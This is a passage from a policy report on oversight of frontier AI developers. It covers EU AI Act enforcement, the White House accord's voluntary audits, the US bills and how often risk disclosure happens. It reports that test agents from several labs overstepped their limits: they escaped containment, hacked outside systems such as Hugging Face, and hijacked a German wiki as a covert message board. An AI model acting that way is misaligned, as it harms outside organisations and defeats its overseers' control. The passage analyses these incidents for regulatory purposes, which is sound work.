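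In the other incident, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website and used it as a message board. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported this, while The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission as saying it had. The accounts may differ because OpenAI filed late. The Next Web adds that nobody had demonstrated any measurable harm, and that the Code sets no obvious deadline for reporting a model's misbehaviour when it has no concrete consequences. Yet such incidents could be the most useful warnings. For example, the agents' unauthorised messages might have warned of the Hugging Face attack.

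### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). A developer with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A fine of that size could plausibly influence when a company releases a model.

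The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Model Reports are long and technical, and checking one properly might mean repeating some of the company's tests. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

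The Commission first used its powers in late August, when it demanded information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies received requests, according to Soares. The safety questions covered how companies secure their models, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that AI companies should "get their house in order" and that the EU could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

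In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) revealed that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. This is some of the clearest evidence so far that a regulator needs the power to demand information, because these companies were cooperating and still did not volunteer enough.

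Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. Google had also disclosed in September that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a test, but Bloomberg's report concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic.

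Some of the Commission's strongest powers would do little about incidents like these. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can respond to a threatened restriction by saying it has shut down the model and is using another. OpenAI had already stopped using its research prototype by the end of July. The Commission can't usefully recall a model that was never on the market, so a fine or an order to improve safeguards would be more relevant.

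### Whether the Act covers internal tests

OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the Act did not apply. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Constantin reports that some lawyers think this puts the incidents outside the Commission's jurisdiction. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around placing things on the market. He sees no clear consensus on how it applies to models still in testing.

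The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the large pre-training run until its retirement. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires developers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. If the exemption covered everything before release, the reference to development would apply only to models that companies keep developing once they are on the market.

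OpenAI's case is complicated because the company tested both GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and an unreleased prototype. An exemption for models not yet on the market would not clearly cover the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would much more plausibly cover those of the prototype.

The Act also excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption. The agents did act on real systems, but that wording seems aimed at tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents contained. The Act's drafters probably did not consider whether an accidental escape turns an internal test into a real-world one.

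Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This describes what went wrong quite well, but it doesn't avoid the exemption, because the research was internal.

The Code goes further than the narrow reading of the Act. Signatories promise to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including during development. Pandit suggests that regulators check whether companies keep these promises. However, the Commission imposes fines for breaking the Act, so a company that broke only a promise in the Code might face no penalty. If the lawyers are right, the EU would have to rely on voluntary commitments when a company first finds out what a dangerous model can do.

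### What the public can learn

Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they make the first judgement about what is necessary. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the summary of a Model Report needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. California's duty to publish does not depend on necessity, so a developer covered by both sets of rules may have to publish more under California's.

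The Act's confidentiality rules protect what companies send to the AI Office, which is reasonable because a full Model Report could help attackers and competitors. But outsiders can't compare the published summary with the original. They can't see the random samples of a model's answers or judge whether those samples support the company's conclusion. They also can't normally tell whether a Model Report arrived on time, whether the office found it convincing, or whether the office asked for changes.

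It may be hard to confirm even that an incident report exists, as the conflicting accounts of the German website show. Independent researchers revealed the RubyGems incident, and a journalist established by asking the Commission that no formal report existed. The AI Office could publish how many incident reports it receives and how many arrive late without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

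The public can learn more if outside evaluators use their right to publish about released models, or if the Commission explains its findings in a formal decision. An investigation of OpenAI might also settle whether the Act covers internal tests, and every other developer would then know what it has to report.

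## Voluntary audits and proposed federal law: the White House accord

The US has no federal law like the one that lets the European Commission demand information from frontier developers and fine them, and relies on companies' promises instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which the White House listed as SpaceX by December). They promised, among other things, to bring in outside auditors.

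### The four commitments

The accord calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
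- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of the above and ensures that the company acts on them.

The accord largely follows the structure that large companies already use to manage their finances, which includes accounting controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. But the accord lacks the legal backing that financial audits have. Regulators decide who may audit a public company, and the company must publish the auditor's opinion.

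The clause about hacking follows the year's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's second and fourth layers could help with that kind of failure, because an internal team that reports to a board committee can raise warnings without going through executives.

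The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but for now they are not legally required. Trump called the accord "morally binding". No foreign developer signed, and neither did Amazon or Microsoft, which both took part in the Frontier Model Forum's information sharing.

### The December deadlines

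The accord set no dates, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment to a board review is less firm: each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

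The companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards, so they may have to agree on the scope of an audit before they know what the auditor will check. The board committees are due to meet a month after the companies hire auditors. An auditor could hardly finish a serious assessment of a frontier developer in that time, so the first compliance reviews will probably rely on what the companies' own staff tell the board.

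The description of the auditor's job also changed between September and December. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. In the December statement, the internal team and the auditor are both "to monitor model safety". This wording could mean continuous work, or it could be loose drafting.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He used to head the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he knows financial auditing well. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The task force has asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The 120-day period ends in mid-February, too early for the task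 force to learn much from the audits.

### What the accord leaves open

The companies will apparently choose and pay their auditors, since the December statement has them do the hiring. Nothing in the published commitments lets the government reject an auditor. The accord also has no rule on what the auditor may see. A company could claim to have met the commitment whether it hands over its internal test records and its agents' activity logs or just a set of written policies.

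Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The companies also did not promise to publish the results. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and neither the public nor the government has a right to it. The public might therefore learn that a company has hired an auditor but not what the auditor found.

The December statement requires controls around "critical areas", a term that nobody has defined, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The term most naturally refers to the risks named in the accord, but a company could read it more narrowly. Faisal also reports that the task force and the companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum. This is efficient, but it places the industry's own body, which has argued for narrow reporting duties, between the government and the developers.

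A company that breaks its promises faces no set penalty, although in October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A breach could also create legal risk under older consumer protection law, which generally prohibits companies from deceiving their customers. A company that advertised an audit it never had would be taking that risk, but one that hired a weak auditor and described the audit accurately would probably be safe.

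### What makes an audit independent

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that these gaps could let two companies meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. She gives the example of an audit firm that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and writes a favourable report. If the firm had helped design the controls, it would be judging its own work. If the main risks fell outside the scope, customers might still take the report as an endorsement of the whole system.

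Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, work to defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to outside review of the quality of their work. They would also need enough evidence and the freedom to report unwelcome findings. Her company sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. But most of her list is standard in financial auditing, and the rule against auditing one's own work is hard to dispute.

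Payment is the harder problem, as it will be for Illinois's audits, because an auditor has a reason to be lenient with a client that pays it and can replace it. METR avoids this by relying on donations. Donations can support one nonprofit, but they may not fund enough auditors for the six companies that need them by the end of December.

Few organisations have all the necessary skills. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while professional auditors know how to examine a company's governance and records, and that having one skill does not imply having the other. She cites one attempt to combine them, by the American accountants' professional body, which pairs a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. This seems better suited to assessing companies that sell or use agents than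 to finding out whether an unreleased model could escape its developer.

Miles Brundage runs an institute that promotes audits of frontier AI developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), he and his colleagues define these audits as rigorous checks of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep access to non-public information. They argue that an audit should cover the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes decisions about safety. They also propose four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of a particular system over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor.

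The accord does not specify what level of assurance an audit must provide. Either a few weeks of testing on one model or a team with the employee-like access METR now has at Anthropic would arguably satisfy it. If companies had to state which level of assurance their auditor could offer, readers could at least distinguish between the two. *Audit Cards* proposes disclosing an assessor's background, access and conflicts of interest, which would serve much the same purpose and require very little of the companies.

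### How companies kept their 2023 promises

The White House has tried voluntary commitments before. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden administration, listed in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders attack their models before release, protect unreleased models against theft, encourage outsiders to report flaws, and publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

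Wang, Huang and colleagues graded all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the study that the Transparency Index cites on model theft. They scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight promises. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models against theft, with an average of 17%.

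A low score shows only that a company had published little that would let anyone judge whether its models were protected. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should disclose how they are meeting their public commitments, in a form others can verify.

The accord provides for stronger checks than the 2023 promises did, but less public disclosure. An outside auditor could examine a company's security, which Wang and colleagues had no way to do. But in 2023 the companies promised public reports, so critics had something specific to object to when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Anyone who tried to grade the six signatories on the accord in the same way would have very little evidence, because almost everything they promised happens inside the companies.

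### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would make federal oversight compulsory. None was law as of early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

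The proposals differ in how the government would use these powers. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

Approval before release would do little about a model like the OpenAI research prototype that helped to hack Hugging Face in 2026, because OpenAI never meant to release it. Evaluators inside the company would have a better chance of noticing such a model. The SAFE AI Act's provision for these evaluators resembles METR's arrangement at Anthropic, except that the evaluators would have legal backing and the company could not ask them to leave.

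The SAFE AI Act's weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in mid-2028, several months after Illinois's audit requirement. The president would also have to sign it. Mascellino reports that Trump has pushed back on calls for new safety rules and thinks AI companies should police themselves.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

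Both OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for federal legislation before they signed the accord. In a blueprint published on 2 June 2026, OpenAI wrote that "the world needs more than voluntary commitments". Khan (2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

OpenAI proposed that Congress turn the main features of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national law that would replace the state laws. Developers would publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed the rules, including their own frameworks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, would have to evaluate frontier models before release.

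This evaluation would have less force than it appears to, because CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. The evaluation could still be useful without a veto if CAISI finished it, because a company that ignored a bad result would have to explain itself if something went wrong.

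Khan makes a similar criticism of the transparency reports. The developer would write its own framework, report on it and decide what to redact, with exceptions that she considers "broad enough to absorb almost anything". The yearly audit would not solve this, since it would test whether the developer had followed its framework, not whether its report was complete. She proposes that the developer file an unredacted copy with a regulator and that someone settle disputes over redactions. The EU's Code of Practice already provides for the unredacted copy. The accord provides for neither, but it has little need for a redaction procedure because the companies have not promised to publish anything.

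If Congress replaced state law before a federal evaluation system was ready, developers would temporarily have fewer binding duties than they have now. A single sentence in a federal statute could replace state law, but building a working evaluation system could take years, partly because there are no agreed methods for measuring some risks, such as loss of control. Khan points to the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. The three proposals in Congress avoid most of this danger by leaving stronger state laws in place.

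Anthropic published its own framework eight days after OpenAI. It proposed testing modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. On the central question of government power over releases, the congressional proposals are closer to Anthropic's plan than to OpenAI's. Khan doubts that either company should have much say in how the government measures its models. She suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, the government could assess their models faster and more independently than a new industry of private auditors could.

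### Whether to start with voluntary audits

The best argument for the accord is speed. If the companies keep to their dates, all six will have outside auditors a year before Illinois starts to require them and well before any federal law could. Lawmakers also don't yet know what a good audit of a frontier developer looks like, so if they passed a law now, they would have to guess at the details or leave them to later rules. A year of voluntary audits could show what access auditors need and how long the work takes.

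Voluntary terms also made agreement easier. *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (The Hitavada, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" and something the whole industry could agree on. That is an exaggeration, since some developers didn't sign, but the six signatories include xAI, which has ignored other voluntary requests, and Meta, which refused to sign the EU Code. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

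These arguments depend on people outside the companies learning something from the audits. If every report stays with a board committee, Congress will know no more about auditing in a year than it does now. The companies could fix this by publishing the auditor's name, terms of access and main findings. Withholding even the terms of access would be hard to justify on security grounds.

Another danger is that the companies will end up writing the rules. In *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, Cofone (2026) argues that AI providers, not regulators, increasingly set the standards by which others measure their systems. The accord came three months later and fits this pattern, since the signatories will set their own minimum standards and hire their own auditors.

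Much of the disagreement is over whether voluntary audits make a law more or less likely. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* accepts voluntary rules as a temporary measure, but warns that treating them as permanent could lead to "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability". The signatories and the White House already seem to differ on this. Anthropic's Dario Amodei stressed that the accord was only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks, in Basu's account, treated the job as done. *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) argues that Congress should act now rather than leave the matter to the states, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations.

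Voluntary commitments have sometimes led to legislation and sometimes not. The promises that companies made in Seoul in 2024 became part of the basis for California's SB 53 within about sixteen months. The 2023 White House commitments led to an executive order that the next president cancelled, and Congress never followed it with a law. The difference may be that California had a legislator who had already written one AI safety bill and was ready to turn the promises into another. Congress now has three proposals to consider, so it is better prepared than it was in 2023, but any bill would still need the signature of a president who regards the accord as proof that the companies can police themselves.

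## What should be disclosed, and how often

The White House accord would bring auditors into six companies, but their findings would go only to the companies' boards. System cards are public, but often nobody outside the company has checked them. The table compares the main arrangements by who writes the report, who reads it, when it is due, and what checks or penalties apply.

| Arrangement | Who writes it | Who reads it | When it is due | Check or penalty |
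|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card (voluntary) | Developer | Anyone | Usually at release | Public criticism |
| Transparency Index | Academics | Anyone | About once a year | A low score |
| AI Safety Index | Nonprofit and expert panel | Anyone | About twice a year | A low grade |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | METR | Anyone, after redactions | Once so far | METR saw internal evidence; no penalty |
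| Anthropic's risk reports | Developer | Anyone, after redactions | Every 3 to 6 months | Outside review in some cases; no penalty |
| California transparency report | Developer | Anyone, after redactions | At release | Fine of up to $1 million |
| California internal-use summary | Developer | A few state officials | Every 3 months, or on the company's own schedule | Fine of up to $1 million |
| California incident report | Developer | State officials | Within 15 days | Fine of up to $1 million |
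| Illinois audit | Auditor hired by the developer | Anyone, after redactions | Yearly from 2028 | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Model Report | Developer | European AI Office | When the model goes on the market, then updates | Investigation; fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU serious incident report | Developer | European AI Office | Within 2 to 15 days | Investigation; fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
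| White House accord audit | Auditor hired by the developer | Board committee | No deadline for results | None |

Developers write most of these reports. Other writers either work mainly from public documents, as the two scorecards do, or need the developer to give them access. Illinois will require developers to give auditors access from 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer will still choose the auditor.

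The largest fines apply to reports that the public can't read. A company that sends the AI Office a poor Model Report could be fined hundreds of millions of euros, but outside experts will never be able to point out the report's flaws. They can criticize system cards, which are public, but a state can fine a company at most a few million dollars over one.

Internal use is the largest gap in the table. No law lets the public see risk test results for a model that a company uses but never releases. California, New York and Illinois require confidential summaries of any risk assessments of internal use. A New York developer that wants to depart from the three-month schedule must agree on a different one with the regulator, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In California, the company chooses the schedule and informs the state, so officials who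 thought a yearly summary too slow would have to argue that it was not "reasonable".

### Reasons to withhold

Companies have four main reasons for withholding safety information: trade secrets, security, the risk of helping attackers, and legal exposure.

Trade secrets are a concern when evidence about a risk also shows how to build a better model, as in METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic. But readers rarely need that kind of detail. A rival gains little from knowing which risks a company tested for, who did the testing, how long they had, and what result would have stopped the release. None of the three system cards that researchers graded against the STREAM standard in 2025 stated what result would have stopped the release.

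Security is a better reason to withhold details about a model than to withhold a company's policies for handling its models, which would reveal almost nothing to a thief. METR accepted in January 2025 that transparency sometimes conflicts with security, and that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some protection against theft. It wanted companies to publish their policies for deciding when to build larger models, when to disclose dangerous capabilities, and how to reduce the risks of internal use, but it did not ask them to share everything about their models.

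METR also compared disclosing dangerous capabilities to disclosing software flaws, which researchers don't necessarily announce immediately. This comparison supports some delay, but a software company can usually fix a flaw, after which publishing it does little harm. A model that can design a pathogen may keep that ability for as long as it exists, so a company could postpone disclosure indefinitely unless someone set a deadline.

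The risk that disclosure will help attackers is greatest in biology. A test question that reveals which step of making a weapon is hardest would be useful to a terrorist, and the model's answer might be too. This is a good reason to withhold the question, but a much weaker reason to withhold the score, and no reason to withhold how the testers were paid.

Legal exposure is the least convincing of the four reasons, though probably a powerful one inside companies. Someone harmed by a model could use the developer's own report as evidence that it knew of the danger. The EU Code addresses part of this fear. In the final text, Samwald and colleagues wrote that signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That might reassure a company that reports promptly, before it knows who was at fault. It doesn't prevent a lawsuit based on the reported facts,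 and it shouldn't, because a company's wish to avoid paying for harm it caused is no reason for the public to want less information.

### The incentive not to look

Requiring a company to report what it finds also gives it a reason to look less carefully. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company has to report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum requirements for the assessment, the company benefits from skipping it or doing it less rigorously.

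California's rule on internal use may have this problem. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that has made no assessment apparently has nothing to summarise. The law limits this somewhat by requiring developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they assess the risks of internal use, and to follow those frameworks. But each developer writes its own framework, and so largely sets its own minimum.

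A weak assessment is harder to notice than a missing one, because everything in the report can be true. Suppose a company gives its testers two days with a model, when two weeks of work on prompts and tools would have doubled the model's score on a hacking test. The report will give the lower score accurately, and readers will find it reassuring.

The obvious remedy is to set minimum requirements for testing as well as reporting, which the EU Code does in part. Signatories must carry out a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. They must also run lighter tests throughout the model's life, at points they define in advance and justify in the framework they send to the AI Office. These points might be after a set time, after using a certain amount of computing power, or before giving more people access. If the points are sensible, a company could not easily claim that it had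 no occasion to test a model its staff had been using for months.

The Code specifies which risks to test for and when, but lets the company choose the tests, since any named in the Code would soon be obsolete. This means a company can choose easy tests. Somebody has to judge whether they were good enough, and the Commission's small evaluation unit can't examine every model closely.

Lawmakers can also make it less risky for companies to look for problems. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that officials learn about a problem without punishing the company that looked for it. This would work better in an industry with hundreds of firms. There are so few frontier developers that officials and rivals could often guess which company a report described, though even weak anonymity might help with minor incidents that several companies had experienced.

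### Different versions for different readers

Most reasons for secrecy apply to some readers and not others, so companies can prepare several versions of the same report. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies already promised two, one for the public and a fuller one for "trusted actors" such as home governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considers that promise together with another from the same document, to assess risks before and during training. Together, the two promises imply that a company should tell its government something about a model the public may not know exists.

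The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three tiers for the results of biological safety tests: public release, release only to trusted expert networks, and no release outside the company. Information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it more widely won't help attackers or draw their attention to a danger. This caution makes sense for laboratory methods. Applied to a whole safety report, the same rule would keep too much private, because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to disclose, and a company can nearly always imagine some way a fact might help an attacker.

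METR published its views in *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (June 2025). In a 2026 pilot, it tested a form of tiered disclosure, writing a private report for each company before the public one. The process METR described included no separate version for governments, which could have acted on the findings. METR has since called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and what they should disclose to the public.

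Anthropic's current policy has the most detailed tiers of disclosure of any voluntary arrangement described here. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic shares the final, unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted one with all staff who have regular clearance. In the public version, Anthropic notes each redaction and aims to give a brief reason for it. In a full external review, the reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must remove to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable and whether any bear on points where the reviewers disagree with the company.

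Letting employees read the unredacted report is a good way to deal with redactions that outside readers can't judge. Someone who has read a blacked-out paragraph can tell them whether it matters. If 200 employees know what was removed, it is also riskier for a company to claim "trade secrets" to hide something embarrassing, since any of them might object.

Anthropic has to arrange a full external review of a risk report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report both covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that outsiders can't assess its conclusions. Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether the redactions are heavy enough to count. Under the policy, reviewers in the full process may publish anything that isn't confidential. METR's October 2026 review of part of an Anthropic risk report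 ran on narrower terms, under which Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

Sending the fuller version to a government is useful only if the officials who receive it can act on it. Arnold and Llerena argue that a report kept inside a state agency with little authority costs almost as much to produce as one that informs decisions. They want states to pass information to their governors and legislatures, and to the federal government where national security is involved. They also point out that Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. American officials could then learn about an American company's model from the Commission if they had no domestic source.

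A public version of a report still matters when officials have the full one. After the Hugging Face breach, many of the most useful questions came from academics, hobbyists and employees of rival companies, and Arnold and Llerena note that most outside experts don't work for governments. A confidential report about the breach would have reached very few of them. Tiered disclosure works best when the company keeps dangerous details confidential but publishes its findings, an outline of its methods and the reasons for its decision, so that anyone can criticise them.

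### Reports tied to releases

Lawmakers in California and New York tied their main public report to a model's release, and the EU Code does the same with its Model Report. This was convenient because developers were already testing models and writing system cards at that point. It also makes late reports easy to spot, since launches are public and anyone can check whether a report came with the model.

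The weeks before a launch are a bad time for careful work. A rival may be about to release something better, and every day of delay costs money. If the company can't launch without a document, it will finish the document on time, whatever its quality. Safety researchers then spend those weeks meeting a deadline when they might have been investigating a strange result. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR has argued that periodic reporting would save time and remove this incentive to rush.

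Anthropic's experience suggests that periodic deadlines can also lead developers to rush their tests. Its first safety policy required it to test its models every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and that the extra time had improved its elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

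That is one company's account of why it relaxed its own rule, but it is plausible, and it is a reason against very short reporting intervals. It also shows the advantage of a deadline that isn't tied to a launch. Anthropic could take three extra days to do the work better because the delay held up no product. A team holding up a flagship model would have found it much harder to ask for the same three days.

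Reporting only at release also misses some of the most serious risks. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before sale suits cars and toys because the main danger is to the customer. A frontier model can do harm before it has any customers. Thieves might steal it, employees might misuse it, or it might act against its developer during training or internal use. Theft is the hardest of these to undo. A company can quickly stop using a model, but someone with good access can still steal it for as long as the company keeps a copy.

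A disclosure rule tied to release could encourage secrecy. If a company faces testing, paperwork and criticism when it releases a model but not when it uses the model internally, it has one more reason to keep its best model to itself. This reason is probably weak at present, since developers need revenue, but it would become stronger if an unreleased model were worth more for internal research than as a product.

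### The case for quarterly reports

A quarterly report would cover the models the company was using on a given date. It could include an unreleased model if that model was much more capable than anything available to the public. The company might publish the report a month or more after that date, to give staff time to write it and reduce the risk of revealing an upcoming product.

Periodic reports can also cover questions that system cards usually leave out. GovAI notes that Anthropic's risk reports overlap with its system cards on threats, test results and safeguards, but add an assessment of the overall risk and the company's reasons for continuing. In each report, Anthropic must also review the decisions it has made since the previous report to use certain models internally and consider whether they still seem reasonable, which it cannot do in a system card written on launch day.

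The most serious objection to quarterly reports is that they may arrive after the harm. A model put into use the day after a deadline could run for three months before anyone outside the company hears of it. Readers have to treat the last report as evidence about the next model. This is reasonable if progress is gradual and the company's safeguards are strong enough for models somewhat better than the ones it has tested. It becomes less reasonable as progress speeds up. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, the company now makes about as much progress in three months as it used to make in six.

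Developers could add reports triggered by particular events. Anthropic has promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any it has publicly analysed. It also promises an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Requiring a report before internal use begins would provide the information in time, but it would recreate the rush before release at an even earlier stage, and companies would resist describing products they hadn't announced. A short confidential notice to a regulator would reduce much of that resistance.

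The other common objection is about staff time. Good risk reports mostly have to be written by the people who test and secure the models, and there are few of them. Four reports a year could take up a good deal of their time and still repeat each other. Readers would soon stop opening the reports if little changed between them.

Repetition is fairly easy to reduce. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, and the EU Code lets companies reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. A quarterly report could mainly describe what had changed, with a full assessment once or twice a year. The burden would also be lighter if the periodic report replaced part of the system card. If lawmakers require quarterly reports on top of all the existing duties, the companies' complaint will be justified.

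In the case of the Hugging Face breach, preparing a quarterly report might have done more good than publishing it. The quarter ending 30 June 2026 included the warning signs that an OpenAI team saw in late May, but a report published a month later would have come out after the attack in July. It also might not have mentioned the signs, because some of OpenAI's leaders had missed them or their significance. To prepare the report, though, somebody would have had to ask every team, before the attack, whether its agents had done anything unexpected.

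### A worked example

Suppose a large developer starts using a new frontier model internally on 1 February 2027 and releases it on 1 June. The developer has signed the EU Code and falls under California's and New York's laws. It has assessed the risks of internal use and sends the states its summaries at the end of each calendar quarter. For the voluntary arrangements, suppose also that it follows Anthropic's policy and that METR repeats its pilot on the same dates as in 2026. The table gives the date of the first report under each arrangement and the delay since internal use began.

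| Arrangement | First report | Who sees it | Delay | If the company never releases the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis under Anthropic's policy | 3 March at the latest, if the company recognises much greater risk on the first day | Anyone, after redactions | 30 days | Same |
| State internal-use summary | 31 March | A few state officials | 58 days | Same |
| METR's pilot | Mid-May | Anyone, after redactions | About 104 days | Same |
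| State transparency report or system card | 1 June | Anyone, after redactions | 120 days | No report |
| EU Model Report | 1 June | European AI Office | 120 days | No report |
| White House accord audit | No date | Board committee | Unknown | Same |

The law does not require the company to tell the public anything specific about the released model until 120 days after internal use began. State officials receive a summary in about half that time if the company reports every three months. On a six-month schedule, which California might accept as reasonable, the summary would be due on 30 June, 149 days after internal use began and four weeks after the system card was published.

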